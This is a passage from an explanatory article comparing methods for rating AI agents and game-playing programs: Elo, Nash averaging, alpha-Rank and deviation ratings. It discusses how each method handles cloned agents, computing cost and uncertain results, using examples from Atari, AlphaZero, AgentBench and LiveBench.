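| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gets the favourite wrong in two of the three matches. The extended system, which gives each player two extra numbers to capture cycles, gets all three right. But Lanctot and colleagues point out that copies of an agent can still distort the ratings.

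Copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings even without a cycle. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, agent A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent of the time, and A beats C 90 percent of the time. With one copy of each agent, Elo predicts that A beats C about 78 percent of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63 percent, because the many close games against the copies pull all the ratings closer together.

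### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a score that ignores redundant copies. They imagine a game in which two players each choose an agent, or a mixture of agents with set probabilities, and the agents then compete. A player's payoff is the logarithm of the odds that their agent wins. Some mixture never loses on average, whatever the opponent chooses, and two players who both use it are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by switching. The *Nash average* of an agent is its average payoff against that mixture. (Maximal lotteries come from a similar game.)

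In rock, paper, scissors, the unbeatable mixture is one third of each. After the second rock arrives, the two rocks must share one third between them. Any split works, so Balduzzi and colleagues choose the mixture with the highest *entropy*, which is the most even one. Each rock gets one sixth. With a win still worth 1, paper's score against this mixture is

1/6 + 1/6 − 1/3 = 0.

Scissors and both rocks also score zero, so the copy has changed nothing.

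This is the right result if the second rock is there by accident. But if the entries are a fair sample of the opponents in a coming tournament, half the players there will choose rock. Paper is then the best choice, and its plain average of 0.25 is its expected score. Ignoring copies discards information about how common each kind of opponent is.

A small change in win rates can also change Nash averages a lot. Suppose the first of three agents beats the second 82 percent of the time, and the second beats the third 82 percent of the time. If the third beats the first 50.5 percent of the time, the agents form a cycle and all score zero. If the first instead beats the third 50.5 percent of the time, it beats both of the others, and the unbeatable mixture contains only the first agent. The second agent's score then drops from 0 to −1.5, although its own results are the same.

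Nash averaging also works for agents that attempt tasks instead of playing each other. One player picks agents, and the other picks tasks to make them fail. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents and 54 Atari games, and found that a human tied with the best programs. They concluded that the programs had not yet surpassed human play and the usual set of games favoured the programs.

Lanctot and colleagues find three problems with this version.

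- It needs comparable scores. Without rescaling, the task player would choose only the skiing game, because of its extreme scores.
- It discards most of the tasks. In their own Atari comparison of eight programs, only four of the 54 games received any weight. On AgentBench, which tests language models on eight tasks, web shopping got 86.5 percent of the weight and housekeeping the rest. Web shopping was the only task on which GPT-4 didn't come first, so GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-turbo.
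- It depends heavily on who takes part. When a human and a random player joined the eight Atari programs, the method again chose four games, but only one of them was the same.

They also object that an evaluator can't give a task more weight by repeating it, since copies make no difference. Balduzzi and colleagues had acknowledged that their method takes control away from the user and may be too adversarial for some purposes. It is a worst-case rule because it chooses the hardest mixture of tasks, which is reasonable if the evaluator expects an opponent to choose them. But when the evaluator knows roughly which tasks will come up, the method has the same fault as maximin, because one unusual task can decide the ranking.

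### How α-Rank works

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) replaces the unbeatable mixture with a simulated population. For a game between two players with the same options, the method works as follows.

1. Record how well each agent does against each of the others.
2. Start with a population of *m* individuals that all use the same agent, for example rock.
3. Introduce one mutant that uses a different agent, chosen at random. From time to time, an individual compares its results with another's and may copy it. It is more likely to copy an individual that does better.
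4. Calculate the probability that the mutant's agent takes over the whole population. Mutations are so rare that each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears.
5. Repeat from whichever agent the population now uses. The population moves from agent to agent with fixed probabilities, which makes the process a *Markov chain*.
6. Score each agent by the share of time the population spends using it in the long run.

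If *d* is the mutant's payoff minus the payoff of the individuals it meets, its chance of taking over is

(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd)),

or 1/m if *d* is zero. The number α sets the strength of selection. When α is 0, results don't matter, and any mutant in a population of 50 has a 2 percent chance. When α is 0.1, a paper mutant among rocks has *d* = 2 and takes over about 18 percent of the time, while a scissors mutant does so about once in 100,000 tries. When α is 1, paper's chance is about 86 percent.

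With a very large α, a mutant almost always takes over if it is better and almost never if it is worse, however small the difference. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing. They illustrate the effect of α with a version of rock, paper, scissors in which some wins are worth more than others. The Nash equilibrium is to play rock 1/16 of the time, paper 5/8 and scissors 5/16. At moderate α the population uses paper most, but at very large α it spends a third of its time on each. The score then depends only on who beats whom, not by how much, as with pairwise majority.

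They also ranked 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at different stages of training. The population spent 39 percent of its time on the version from 99.4 percent of the way through, which came first, and 22 percent on the version from 93.9 percent, which came second. More training didn't always help, since the version from 86.4 percent came fifth, ahead of versions from 88.8, 90.3 and 93.3 percent.

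But copies do affect α-Rank's scores. Suppose α is very large and we add the second rock. Only one of the three possible mutants can displace a population of paper or of either rock, but two can displace scissors, so each spell of scissors lasts half as long. The population spends 40 percent of its time on paper and 20 percent on each of the others. Paper ranks first again, for much the same reason as under the plain average.

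### Computing cost and uncertain results

In games with several roles, α-Rank uses a separate population for each role and must consider every combination of agents. With *k* agents for each of *N* roles, there are k^N combinations. Omidshafiei and colleagues call the method tractable because its running time is polynomial in the number of combinations. Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2019), in *α^α-Rank*, object that this number grows exponentially with the number of roles.

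According to Yang and colleagues, the developers of α-Rank replied that the method's input is the full table of results. Yang and colleagues answer that the travelling salesman problem would also look easy if we assumed that someone had already listed every possible route. This is a fair criticism of the word "tractable", but it matters little for two-player contests like the chess one, where the population had only 56 possible states.

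Yang and colleagues also estimate that just setting up the Markov chain for 20 players with eight agents each would cost about a trillion dollars, but their stated formula and prices give only about $72,000. Memory is a more serious obstacle, since the chain would have about 1.6 × 10²⁰ non-zero entries. Their method samples combinations instead of storing the whole chain. They used it on a problem with 33 million combinations, though in the worst case it takes as long as the original α-Rank.

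Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, raise a problem that affects small contests too. Elo and α-Rank treat measured results as exact, but evaluators usually estimate them from a limited number of games. In the example with the 50.5 percent win rate, α-Rank with a very large α gives each agent a third of the time if the third agent narrowly beats the first, but gives the first agent all of the time if it narrowly beats the third. A few lucky games could decide which ranking results.

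Rowland and colleagues prove how many games are enough to avoid such mistakes. Suppose there are two players, ten agents, and results between −1 and 1. If any two agents' average results against the same opponent differ by at least 0.1, about 6,600 games per pairing guarantee the right ranking with 90 percent confidence. If the smallest difference is 0.05, the number is four times as large.

This guarantee is conservative, and an evaluator can play fewer games by choosing them well. Rowland and colleagues keep testing only the pairs whose order is still uncertain, and calculate the range of scores consistent with that uncertainty. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021) instead proposes playing whichever game is expected to reveal most about the final scores, since the order of some closely matched pairs hardly affects them.

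### Deviation ratings

Adding copies doesn't change the scores from Nash averaging, but this holds only in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Other games can have many equilibria that give different scores, and these equilibria can be very hard to find. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to games with any number of players and any payoffs.

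Suppose an adviser randomly draws a combination of agents, one for each player, from a list with known probabilities. Each player can follow the advice or commit in advance to one agent. That agent's *deviation gain* is how much committing to it would change the player's average result. If no deviation gain is positive, no player has a reason to ignore the adviser.

Marris and colleagues choose the probabilities that make the largest gain as small as possible. They fix the gains that can't go any lower, then repeat the process for the remaining agents until every gain is fixed. These gains are the ratings, and the best possible rating is zero. A copy of an agent always has the same gain as the original, so adding one creates no new restriction and doesn't change any rating.

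They applied the method to LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models, using results from August 2024. In their game, two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task. Each model player's score is their model's lead over the other model on that task, and the task player's score is the size of the gap. The task player therefore looks for tasks that separate the models, not just hard ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place, each with a different strength, such as writing code or summarising.

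A tie is a sensible answer if we don't know what the models will be used for. Someone who needs summaries should look at the summarising scores instead.

Real clones are seldom exact copies, so a proof about exact copies may not be enough. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes a test that adds eight near-copies to a group of eight agents, placing each one just above or just below its original in every task's ranking. The test then checks how well different algorithms rank the original eight.

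### Quality or fit to the pool

Even a score that doesn't change when copies of an agent are added depends on which kinds of agent are present. Without scissors, paper has the best Nash average, and under α-Rank the simulated population spends all its time on paper, although paper plays exactly as before. The early leader in the Concordia contest lost its place in a similar way.

The rules also differ in how much credit they give for beating weak opponents. Suppose agent U beats V 51 percent of the time and W 60 percent of the time, while V beats W 99 percent of the time. V's win rate averages 74 percent and U's only 55.5 percent, so Elo ranks V first. Nash averaging and α-Rank with a large α put U first because U beats both rivals, regardless of V's margin over W. An evaluator should pick U to win a match between U and V, but V to face many opponents like W.

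Scoring agents by persistence can favor agents that make everyone worse off. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A defecting mutant can then take over a population of cooperators, but a cooperating mutant can't take over a population of defectors. With a large α, the population in α-Rank therefore spends almost all its time defecting, although cooperators would get three times as much.

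Omidshafiei and colleagues say their method is descriptive and isn't meant as advice on which agent to use. It describes what would happen if individuals copied whoever did better and new agents appeared at random from the list. That may be a useful forecast for trading programs, if firms do copy successful rivals. The versions of AlphaZero, however, were not competing to survive, so their scores are a summary of who beat whom, calculated with a model of evolution. An agent can spread without being what the evaluator wants, like the weed in the wheat field.

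Marris and colleagues tested what happens when ratings decide which agents survive. They started with eight random strategies for each player, then repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In a zero-sum game, both deviation ratings and plain averages brought the population closer to equilibrium, meaning that players had less to gain by switching strategies. In a general-sum game, only deviation ratings did. But average payoffs changed about equally under the two methods.

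An evaluator who wants to measure progress from year to year can keep a fixed set of opponents and test every new agent against them. New entrants and clones then can't change other agents' scores. The evaluator still has to choose the opponents, and an agent that exploits their weaknesses could score well without being much good against other agents.
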